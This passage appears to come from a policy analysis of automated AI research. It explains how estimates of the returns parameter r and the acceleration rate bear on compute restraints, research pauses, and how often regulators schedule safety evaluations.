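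A narrower estimate of r would matter more for decisions about burdensome restraints on AI development. If r were well below 1, limiting the growth of computing would also limit how far automated research could go, but if r were well above 1, developers could keep accelerating on the computers they already had, and governments would need some control over how those computers were used. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads and to limit how much capabilities can rise in a given period. Such limits would be a heavy burden to impose if progress were going to fade anyway, and a credible estimate of r could show whether they were necessary.

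The speed of any acceleration, which depends on λ − β, affects how often regulators should check on developers. If a rule required a new safety evaluation each time software efficiency doubled, evaluations would be 4.5 months apart at the starting pace in Chan and colleagues' example, but only about two weeks apart once progress was ten times as fast. Regulators who expected progress to reach that pace in 17 months would need automated evaluations much sooner than those who expected it to take 44 months.

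An r very close to 1 would take the longest to tell apart from 1, but the answer would also change the fewest decisions. With a β of 1 and an r of 1.05, progress would become ten times faster only after software efficiency had risen by 20 orders of magnitude, more than the 16 at the top of Forethought's range for the remaining improvements. With an r of 0.95, progress would slow to a tenth of its pace only after an equally large rise.
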